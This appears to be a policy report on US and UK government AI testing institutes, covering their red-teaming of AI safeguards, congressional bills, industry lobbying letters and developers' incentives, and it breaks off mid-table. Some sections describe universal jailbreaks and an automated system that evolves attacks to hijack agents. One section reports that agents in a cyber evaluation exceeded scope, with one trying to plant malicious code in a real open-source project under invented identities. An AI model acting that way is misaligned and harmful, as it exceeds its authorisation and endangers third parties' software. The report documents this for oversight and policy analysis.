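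The UK institute worked with OpenAI over a longer period. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI would strengthen a safeguard and the institute would attack it again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product in some cases and to train the classifiers further in others. OpenAI's other testing campaigns totalled more than 5,000 hours, so the institute was finding problems in a system that many people had already examined.

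The UK institute looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. By the end it could still find them, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that, through its monitoring, it would probably catch and ban a real attacker who tried the same thing. This is a plausible measure of progress, and more informative than a claim that nobody can break the system.

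Anthropic reports similar benefits from the two institutes' attacks on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods, and the company responded by restructuring the safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. A company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend such an expensive change, and an outsider's successful attack makes the change harder to put off. Anthropic credits most of these discoveries to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute made them.

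### Models that nobody submitted

The US institute can test a Chinese model without an agreement if the developer has made it available to download. It has published one evaluation of DeepSeek's models and another that found they promote the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The AI Action Plan calls for both kinds of work. NIST calls these evaluations "rapid-fire". Speed matters because an official deciding whether to allow a foreign model on government computers needs an answer soon after the model's release.

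One of the institute's comparisons measures how much effort an automated system needs to hijack each model when it is working as an agent. Staff built an imitation of Google's office software for the agent to work in and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. The automated system starts with a set of attacks, keeps and varies the more successful ones, and repeats the process. NIST says that the system finds strong attacks against leading models and that Chinese models are much more vulnerable.

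Measuring effort is sensible because a fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. A developer may have trained its model to resist the attacks on the list, while a real attacker would try new ones. The institute can also run the same test on competing companies' models, which gives officials a comparison that no company's own report provides.

The comparison between countries warrants more caution because the institute's official aims include tracking competition with China and supporting the adoption of American AI. Its agreements also let it share results about American models confidentially, so the public may see a Chinese model's failures while only the developer sees an American model's. This gives other governments a reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't make the finding about Chinese models wrong.

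### An evaluation that went out of bounds

On 25 July 2026 the UK institute began a routine hacking evaluation in cyber ranges, which are networks built to resemble real ones. According to an OpenAI statement on outside cyber evaluations, the institute told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test.

The institute's published figures appear to describe the same exercise. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person rejected it, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

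The UK institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protections against hacking, so the 8% of runs with unauthorised actions does not predict how often a paying customer would see such behaviour. But it had not asked the agents to attack anyone outside the test. The institute added a realistic setting and a close analysis of what happened in it.

It also put other people's software at risk, and a volunteer or employee who had never agreed to take part had to stop the attack. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, paused some outside hacking evaluations, and tightened its containment and monitoring. In a later simulation run by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Anthropic said the simulation does not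 predict real-world behaviour, and its rates are not comparable with the UK institute's.

### What the public learns

The institutes published their summary of the Sonnet tests four weeks after the model's release, and their summary of the o1 tests thirteen days after release. So even in this relatively open period, customers could use a model before they could read the government's findings. In June 2026, the administration stopped the US institute from publishing any of its model assessments, according to Transformer.

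This leaves the public more dependent on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how it was tested. In 2024 these mentioned the institutes only briefly. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* said that both institutes had tested Sonnet before its release. OpenAI said in its o1 card that both had evaluated a version of the model, and that the card did not include their evaluations.

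By 2026 the UK institute was getting more credit than its US counterpart. Transformer reports that developers credited several findings to the UK institute and none to the US one. It bases this comparison on two documents, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. The cards are fair evidence that the UK institute is good at finding weaknesses in safeguards before a launch, which would fit its long collaboration with OpenAI.

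They are much weaker evidence that the US institute finds nothing. A developer cannot report a flaw in a launch document if the institute finds it after the launch, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. Much of the institute's work also measures what a model can do, and such tests produce a score or a warning to officials rather than a vulnerability to fix. These explanations would be easier to assess if the US institute could publish its own reports.

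### What remains up to the developer

NIST wrote that the evaluators who tested Sonnet and o1 had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have changed their conclusions. The institutes choose their own questions and methods, but they depend on the developer for model versions, internal documents and enough days to run the test. A developer could therefore make a test easier without interfering with the questions, by delivering the model late or withholding the version without safeguards.

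No one has to act on the results, either. Even when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026, the US institute was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer.

A developer can also decline to submit a model. Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, though it gave access to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and the company had not publicly explained why. The institute could still find problems later, but as Ticong points out, Anthropic could no longer respond by changing the safeguards before launch.

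The British government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models.

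## What has industry asked Congress to do?

A developer can agree to testing without Congress, but only Congress can give the US institute a legal basis or a larger regular budget. Since 2024, several of the biggest AI companies have asked Congress for one or the other in joint letters. None of the letters included a request to give the institute the power to block a model's release.

The signature pages of five letters show how uneven the companies' support has been.

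| Date | Request | Signatories | Large AI developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | $47.7m more for NIST's AI work | 88 | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 29 July 2024 | Authorize the institute | 49 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 21 October 2024 | Pass the authorization before the end of the year | 66 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 15 May 2025 | $47.7m more for NIST's AI work | 24 | Anthropic |
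| 21 April 2026 (to the House) | More money for NIST and the institute, no figure given | 26 | None |

Elon Musk's xAI signed none of them.

### Who organised the letters, and what they argued

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had a part in all five letters, with changing partners. For the April 2024 letter, its partners were the software trade association BSA, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and the digital rights group Public Knowledge, according to *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2024). The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, only signed that letter, but it organised the July letter jointly with Americans for Responsible Innovation. The two groups are listed first among the signatories of the October letter. ITI represents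 80 companies, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026).

In the April letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), the signatories asked Congress to grant NIST's request for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The institute would have received only part of this money. The signatories pointed to NIST's recent budget cut and the poor state of many of its buildings. They argued that better ways of measuring AI's risks would build public trust and so help innovation continue.

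By July the signatories were asking Congress to authorize the institute, and their argument had become more commercial. Many businesses had put off using AI because they worried about the risks. The signatories argued that voluntary standards from the institute would reassure these businesses, especially those that could not afford to design their own tests. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, said the institute was critical to building trust in AI adoption (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). A company that sells AI would benefit from more confident customers whether or not it worried about catastrophic risks.

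The October letter, published by the trade group SIIA (2024), was the most specific. The signatories asked the leaders of both parties to combine a Senate bill and a House bill and pass the result before the session ended. They warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI. This is the only one of the five letters that mentions pre-deployment testing. It was also signed by the most developers, including Anthropic and Google, which both signed for the first time.

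Anthropic may have joined because it had made a testing agreement with the institute less than two months earlier. That does not explain why Google joined, since its AI division had no announced agreement until May 2026. But Google had already backed two other Senate bills on AI testing in July 2024, as Heilweil reported for FedScoop.

Organisations with very different aims signed these letters. The April 2024 signatories include OpenAI, which is trying to build the most advanced AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants that development to stop. Other signatories include Mastercard, the National Retail Federation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to police forces and armies. By October 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the ACLU had dropped out, while Lockheed Martin and the chipmakers AMD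 and Micron had joined. Carnegie Mellon University and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, signed all five letters.

### The same letter for two presidents

The funding letters of 2024, 2025 and 2026 share whole paragraphs, but some of the wording changed. In April 2024, under President Biden, the signatories supported money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". The May 2025 letter, sent under President Trump, omitted "regulate" from the same sentence (copy from Public Knowledge, 2025). The 2024 letter described the money as a foundation for responsible development, while the 2025 letter described it as a way to stop people who threaten public safety and national security from misusing AI.

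The emphasis changed again in 2026, when the House letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation opened with America's lead in AI and asked Congress to support the administration's AI Action Plan. The letter kept the paragraph about NIST's century of expertise in measurement almost word for word.

A joint letter gives the reasons that its organisers thought would persuade Congress that year and that dozens of signatories could accept. There is nothing improper about this, but it makes the letter a poor guide to why any one company signed.

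### What a signature proves

A company risks and commits very little by signing a joint letter. It does not have to contribute money, submit a model or accept the institute's findings, and it shares any criticism with dozens of other companies. A signature is decent evidence that a developer does not mind a public tester with no power to compel companies, but it does little to show that the developer would give up something else to get one.

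Anthropic's signature on the May 2025 letter is the most informative one in the table because it could have annoyed the Trump administration. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, and his outline budget, published two weeks before the letter, did not mention NIST's work on AI. The institute would lose the word "safety" from its name the following month. Anthropic was the only large developer to ask for more money at that point. Even so, the risk was modest, because Anthropic was one of 24 signatories and NIST itself had requested the same sum a year earlier.

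A company's missing signature is even harder to interpret. The organisers may not have approached the company, or it may have preferred to write to Congress separately. OpenAI did not sign the 2025 letter or the 2026 House letter, but by August 2026 it had publicly asked for more funding for the institute.

None of the public statements supporting the Senate bill of February 2026 came from a frontier developer either. The Office of Senator Young collected five, from two advocacy groups, a trade association, a think tank and the nonprofit SeedAI. SIIA hoped the bill would help promote American AI abroad, while the Alliance for Secure AI wanted Congress to follow it with further legislation on how AI affects workers and families.

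### What lobbying disclosures can add

Federal lobbying disclosures could in principle show whether companies did more than sign letters. If a company's filing listed S. 4178, the 2024 Senate bill, it would show that someone the company paid had discussed the bill with officials, but not which side the company took.

The spending figure is even less useful, because a company reports one rounded total for the quarter and does not divide it among subjects. A developer might spend $1 million and list the institute's bill next to export controls, copyright, data centres and tax. The form would look the same whether half of the money went on the institute or lobbyists mentioned the bill once at the end of a meeting.

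Annual lobbying totals for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta cover every issue each company lobbies on, so a rise in OpenAI's total would not mean that it was pushing harder for government testing. Google, Microsoft and Meta were lobbying on many other issues long before the US AI Safety Institute existed. A company's total also normally includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as income, so adding the firms' figures to the company's counts that money twice.

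Filings are better evidence about timing. If a company listed the institute's bill only after Congress had added something else the company wanted, that would suggest the institute was not the main reason for its interest in the bill.

### The bills of 2024

The October letter supported a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it with Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. Two more senators from each party joined them. The bill would have put the institute into law and required it to develop voluntary guidelines and standards.

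Committee Democrats used the July letter to promote Cantwell and Young's bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* described the letter as "urging passage" of the bill, although the letter asked only for authorization and did not name a bill. Some of the companies did support the bill itself. According to Heilweil, OpenAI endorsed it along with two other bills on AI research and education.

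Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, was the main opponent. He filed dozens of amendments before the committee met on 31 July, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). He objected partly that the bill would extend Biden's executive order on AI. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports that he proposed an amendment to rescind the order, which the committee rejected 14 to 12 along party lines. Cantwell replied that the order was not in any of the bills before the committee.

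Cruz also objected to the companies. In his opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Republicans published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the resulting bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers a public body towards its own interests, and predicted that it would protect large companies from competition and drive innovation to China.

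Cruz was right to be suspicious when companies ask for oversight of themselves, but his theory fits this bill badly. An institute that cannot license or block anything cannot keep a smaller rival out of the market. Large companies could still cause a milder form of the same problem by influencing voluntary standards that customers later expect everyone to meet. His complaint about regulation had a firmer basis if the bill also required developers to assess environmental impacts, as Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reports. The committee refused to remove that requirement.

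The committee did accept two of his other amendments. One restricted what federal agencies could require of AI developers in the name of equity or critical race theory. The other, aimed at the industry's influence, would have barred people linked to the big technology companies from working on federal AI policy. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft supported the bill, which the committee then approved with both amendments.

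The House version met much less resistance. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a centre of that name inside NIST. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote on 11 September 2024, along with eight other AI bills. According to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said that the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". So not all Republicans shared Cruz's view.

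Neither bill became law. By December, the best remaining chance was the annual defence policy bill, which Congress reliably passes and to which members often attach unrelated measures. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) describes it as the last bill that observers expected to carry AI legislation in that Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had been working on an AI package to add to it but did not reach a deal, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

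Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) explains that a few Republican hold-outs in the Senate, including Cruz, kept the measures out. They did not need a majority because time was short and leaders of both parties had to agree on what went into the defence bill. Cruz was also about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, so Republicans who disliked the measures had good reason to wait. The support of 66 organisations, including six of the largest AI developers, was not enough to make the institute a priority.

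### The bills of 2026

Young and Cantwell tried again on 26 February 2026, with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat John Hickenlooper. By then the executive order that Cruz had objected to was no longer in force. Obernolte's new House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, followed in June, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously.

The two proposals would create somewhat different bodies. The table compares the Senate bill as introduced, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with the text that went to the House committee, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (House Science Committee, 2026).

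| | Senate bill (S. 3952) | House bill (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices | Measure risks to national and economic security |
| Access to models | Public or volunteered information | Voluntary agreements, including for classified tests |
| Who can see a company's confidential information | Only the company and the institute | No publication without the company's consent |
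| Formal role for industry | A consortium that the head of NIST consults every quarter | Consultation with developers before the institute publishes standards |
| New enforcement powers | None | None |

Read literally, the Senate bill would bar the institute from showing a company's confidential material to the NSA or any other agency, except in aggregated form that does not identify the company. That would complicate the institute's work, because it already tests models with help from specialists in other departments.

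The House bill would also protect companies by barring federal, state and local governments from using what a developer tells the institute about an activity to regulate that activity. A developer could therefore tell the testers about a weakness without giving regulators evidence. The institute's director could choose to publish its evaluations, which matters because the administration stopped publication in June 2026. But an evaluation of an unreleased model depends heavily on information from the developer, so the developer might be able to argue that publishing most of a report required its consent.

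Some provisions would make the institute stronger. The White House would have to include its director in any discussion between agencies about AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, though officials could still ignore the advice. The institute could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay each of them up to the vice president's salary.

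The House bill's main purpose is to give the institute a more secure future, but its provisions would expire five years after becoming law, so the institute and its supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew them in the early 2030s.

The amount of money is also unsettled. The committee's figure is $20 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte had released with Democrat Lori Trahan earlier in June, would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In July, Obernolte told a hearing that the institute would eventually need about $100 million a year.

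### After the November 2026 elections

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. None of the bills the House Science Committee had approved had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December.

The elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January. It gives the institute's share as $100 million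 a year for 2027 to 2029, which matches the June draft but not the version the committee approved.

That leaves very little time. Democrats have less reason to compromise now that they can write their own bill in January. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is already revising the package's frontier safety provisions and may advance them without Obernolte. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies restrictions on chip exports as something Congress might pass before the session ends, but does not mention the institute's authorization in that context.

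Putting the institute into law again depends on a larger AI package, as it did in December 2024. Both parties support that step, but they disagree about other parts of the package, especially how far federal rules should displace state ones. Separating the institute's bill would avoid that dispute, but the package's sponsors would lose a popular provision that could help the rest pass.

Any bill not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The next versions may go further than what the companies requested in their letters. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who may chair the Intelligence Committee, has proposed a NIST-led process for testing and verifying AI models. Lieu, who helped write the voluntary House bill of 2024, will be the fourth most senior House Democrat and is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", Broadband Breakfast reports.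 Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to pass a contested bill in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

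## What does a developer gain and risk by supporting a public evaluator?

A developer that supports a public evaluator may gain technical help, customers and relief from other rules. In exchange, it shows unreleased products to officials and strengthens an office that a later Congress could turn into a regulator. Whether the gains outweigh the risks depends on the company. Each motive for supporting an evaluator should lead to somewhat different behaviour, so the motives can be tested against what developers have done.

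### Expertise that companies cannot hire

A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it has no right to see state secrets. Judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous requires knowing how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is classified. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, this makes the risk hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate.

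Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons. Government specialists tested Claude in a pilot programme, and the company kept the findings confidential, according to Axios's *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic and the agency then built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on real conversations with Claude. The company would have struggled to build the classifier alone because it could not have known which conversations were worrying.

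Developers also want to know who is trying to attack them or misuse their products. Intelligence agencies may learn of a foreign hacking campaign long before its targets do. In April 2026 Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company hoped to build channels for sharing such information across industries, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

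Providing this kind of help is part of both institutes' job. NIST says President Trump has ordered the US institute to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK's AI Security Institute says its work on safeguards is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems. Part of what a developer gains from working with an institute is therefore free security advice from an organization with unusual qualifications.

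This is a good reason to cooperate with government, but a weaker reason to lobby for this particular office. Anthropic got its nuclear expertise from the Department of Energy without going through NIST. The US institute's main advantage is that a company can deal with one office instead of several.

### Tests that every company needs

Good tests are expensive to build and useful to many companies at once. Suppose a new biology test costs 10 units to develop and is worth 4 units to each of five developers. Together they would gain 20, but none would spend 10 to gain 4. They could split the cost, but each would do better by letting the other four pay and using the test for free.

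Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Singer, Bello and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety as a whole. Testing only partly fits the definition, because a company can keep a test to itself. But a private test cannot show how the company's model compares with its rivals', and rivals have little reason to trust a test that a competitor designed.

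Governments may also have to encourage auditors to invest in better tools, since an auditor might otherwise keep selling the test it already has. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to study how a government could reward auditors for developing such tools.

The US institute has begun to produce shared tests with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. In October 2026 Scale announced the first of these, DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a good or a bad purpose. Scale tried them on roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often answered questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

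Scale AI keeps the test questions private so that models cannot learn them. A secret test needs an owner that all the developers trust not to favour one of them. A government office can fill that role more credibly than a developer can.

AI companies could also pay for neutral testing themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, an arrangement that could ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from companies that opt in and assign them accredited private auditors. But if the fees are optional, some companies may leave the others to pay.

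Saving money is an unconvincing explanation for the lobbying, because each of the largest developers could easily pay the US institute's entire $10 million appropriation. But a tester that depended on one company's money would not be neutral, and would lose much of its value to the others.

### Reassuring customers

An outside test can also help a careful company sell its products. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers do not. His main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

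In dollar terms, the used cars in his example are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars sell for the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car on sale is worth only about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

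Akerlof mentions ways markets can avoid this outcome, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of professionals such as doctors. In discussing schools, he also notes that whoever certifies quality must be credible.

AI has a milder version of the problem. A bank can find out whether an AI agent writes good reports, but not easily whether a criminal could hijack it. If customers cannot tell a secure agent from an insecure one, a developer that spends more on security cannot charge more for it. Many of the customers who need this information are well outside the technology industry. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that use it without building it.

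In its public account of working with the two institutes, OpenAI lists greater adoption of AI among the results and says outside analysis builds trust in its systems. The company clearly thinks testing can help sales, though this doesn't prove that trust was its main reason for taking part.

The argument depends on customers seeing the results, which the US institute no longer publishes. A developer can still advertise that the government tested its model, but customers can't tell from that how well the model did. Customers may also care little about some of what the institute tests. A bank that buys software for its call centre has no special reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help terrorists, even though society would benefit.

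Publishing test results would also help some developers at the expense of others. A company that expects to do well should want detailed comparisons, while one with weaker safeguards would prefer a general assurance that experts have looked at the industry's products. A developer's position on publication can therefore reveal more about how well it expects to do than its position on testing does.

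### Government contracts and duplicate tests

The US government is a large customer, and it is starting to use the institute's methods when it buys AI. In March 2026 the institute agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and obtain AI systems. The partners planned to write guidance for testing a system before an agency uses it and to build tools to measure its performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

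A developer that has already worked with the institute may find these assessments easier, because it knows the methods and has fixed the flaws they reveal. It may also be able to influence the methods. But the agreement does not require the institute's approval for sales to the government, so the advantage is probably small for now.

Cooperating with the institute also does not guarantee a developer good relations, or continued business, with the rest of government. Anthropic had worked with the institute since 2024, but the Department of War (the Pentagon) later moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that the designation could legally restrict Claude's use only in work on the department's contracts.

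A strong national tester might also save a developer from satisfying many different ones. Each extra test takes staff time and may require new security arrangements, so a developer would benefit if several governments agreed to accept a single result.

So far the number of testers is growing. In November 2026 New York launched the first state-run AI testing programme, with more than 80 scientists and access to a $500 million computing partnership, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The programme places little burden on developers for now because it can study only what companies disclose publicly. A bigger budget for the US institute would reduce the number of tests only if New York or Britain trusted its results enough to do less testing of their own, which is hard while those results are secret.

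### Heading off stricter rules

Companies sometimes accept mild oversight to avoid stricter regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this strategy. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if companies voluntarily provide much of what the law would achieve, people may decide the rest isn't worth campaigning for.

Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 10 units to the public, which would have to give up 4 to win it, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily cut pollution by enough to give the public 7 units, the law would add only 3, less than the public would give up to win it. The public does better by accepting the voluntary cut, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

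Maxwell and his co-authors also examined actual releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. In their view, under some conditions these cuts leave everyone at least as well off, because nobody has to pay for a political fight.

Experiments suggest that the strategy can work even on people who know the subject well. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek tougher rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If AI developers are following this strategy, they should want their competitors to sign testing agreements too, since one noticeable absence would weaken the case that the industry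 can be trusted.

It is harder to see how much safer an AI model has become than to measure how much a factory has cut its pollution. A developer might therefore get political credit for testing that achieves very little. But the public may also refuse to be reassured without evidence of improvement.

AI developers can also try to avoid stricter rules more directly, by asking Congress to override state laws in the same bill that sets up federal testing. They would then be supporting the institute in exchange for relief from state laws, and would not have to rely on a gradual change in public opinion.

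Companies may also have innocent reasons to improve voluntarily. Lyon noted in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a sign of wasteful production, in which case cutting it also saves money, though he called companies' sudden enthusiasm for voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious". Similarly, an AI developer might welcome the institute's help in finding security flaws even without any threat of regulation.

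### Making life harder for rivals

A company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses a market with one dominant company and many small ones. If a rule raises the small companies' costs, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. It can gain without driving anyone out of business, although an expensive enough rule could do that too.

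One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applied the same idea to companies and other groups that seek favourable regulation.

Suppose the law required a $5 million safety test for every new model. A developer that earns $10 billion a year and releases one model would spend 0.05% of its annual revenue on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter. The start-up might abandon the model, or never try to build one. Developers that let anyone download and modify their models could have a further problem, because they cannot take a model back if a later test reveals a danger.

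The theory has little bearing on current testing, which is voluntary, so a start-up can decline it. The frontier AI market also looks rather different from the one in the model, because a leading developer's most threatening competitors are often other very large companies that can afford testing just as easily. The developer would gain an advantage over them only if they were less prepared, perhaps because they had spent less on safety.

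### Concern about catastrophe

Some AI company leaders may want government testing because they are frightened of what they are building. Competition could explain why they don't slow down on their own.

If two developers could each spend an extra three months testing a model, both would prefer that they both do so. But a company that waits alone may lose its customers to the other, and a dangerous model reaches the public anyway. Each therefore has a reason to hurry, whatever it expects the other to do. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a recent working paper in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model such a race.

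A public evaluator could reduce the pressure to race a little. A developer that cannot check a rival's claims may assume the worst, while a tester with access to both companies' models could tell the government whether the claims were true. Governments would also get earlier warning of a dangerous ability. But a tester without the power to compel companies cannot make a rival wait, so a developer seriously worried about the race should eventually want rules that bind all the leading companies.

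An executive who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe might still oppose letting officials delay a release. She might distrust the government, or believe that the world is safer if her own company builds powerful AI first.

### What the developer risks

Testing exposes valuable secrets. A leak of an unprotected model, or of documents about its safeguards, would help both criminals and competitors. Some of the experts a government recruits for limited periods will also eventually return to industry, possibly to a developer's rival.

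Delay can be expensive too. If a new model would bring in $50 million a week, a two-week delay would cost $100 million in sales, and more if a competitor launched in the meantime. If testing is voluntary, a developer can limit this cost by launching before the tests are finished.

A bad test result can embarrass a company, and even a confidential result may reach other agencies that buy its products. Developers still have some protection, because outside evaluators "have to stay on their good side" to keep their access, according to an expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This dependence makes cooperation less risky for developers, but it may also make the tests less useful to everyone else.

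Keeping results secret reduces the embarrassment but also the commercial benefit, because a developer cannot use an unpublished report to reassure its customers. A company would ideally publish only the good results, but customers who knew it was doing this would discount them.

The largest risk for a developer is that voluntary testing could become compulsory, though this may take years. Congress would find it hard to require a test that nobody in government knows how to run. By funding the institute, it would pay for the methods, staff and secure rooms that a compulsory system needs. Later legislators could then make the test a legal requirement with a fairly short bill. The Federation of American Scientists already sees a growing consensus that evaluation will be a core part of governing frontier AI, and points to laws in the European Union, California, New York and Connecticut.

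A developer might support the institute despite this risk, or even because of it. After a serious accident, Congress might pass binding rules whether or not the institute existed, and rules written without experienced testers could be clumsier and more expensive to follow. A stronger institute might therefore make binding rules more likely but less costly.

### Adding up the costs and benefits

A simple expression combines these considerations:

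V = T + M + qR − D − pC

V is the value to one developer of a better-equipped institute. T is the technical help the developer receives, including its share of any common tests. M is the value of new customers, government contracts and fewer duplicate tests. R is what other rules, such as state laws, would cost the developer, and q is the chance that support for the institute leads to those rules being displaced. D is the loss from disclosure and delay, including any embarrassment. C is the net cost to the developer of binding federal rules, and p is the chance that such rules follow.

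OpenAI's policy proposals of March 2025, signed by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), would affect several of these terms at once. The company asked for classified threat intelligence, which would raise T, an easier route to government contracts, which would raise M, and relief from state laws, which would raise q. It also asked for strong protection for shared information, which would lower D.

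The numbers below are invented to show how the expression works, and are not estimates for any real company. Suppose that T = 3, M = 4, q = 0.3, R = 20, D = 2, p = 0.2 and C = 15. Then:

V = 3 + 4 + (0.3 × 20) − 2 − (0.2 × 15) = 8

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Case (invented units) | T + M | qR | D | pC | V |
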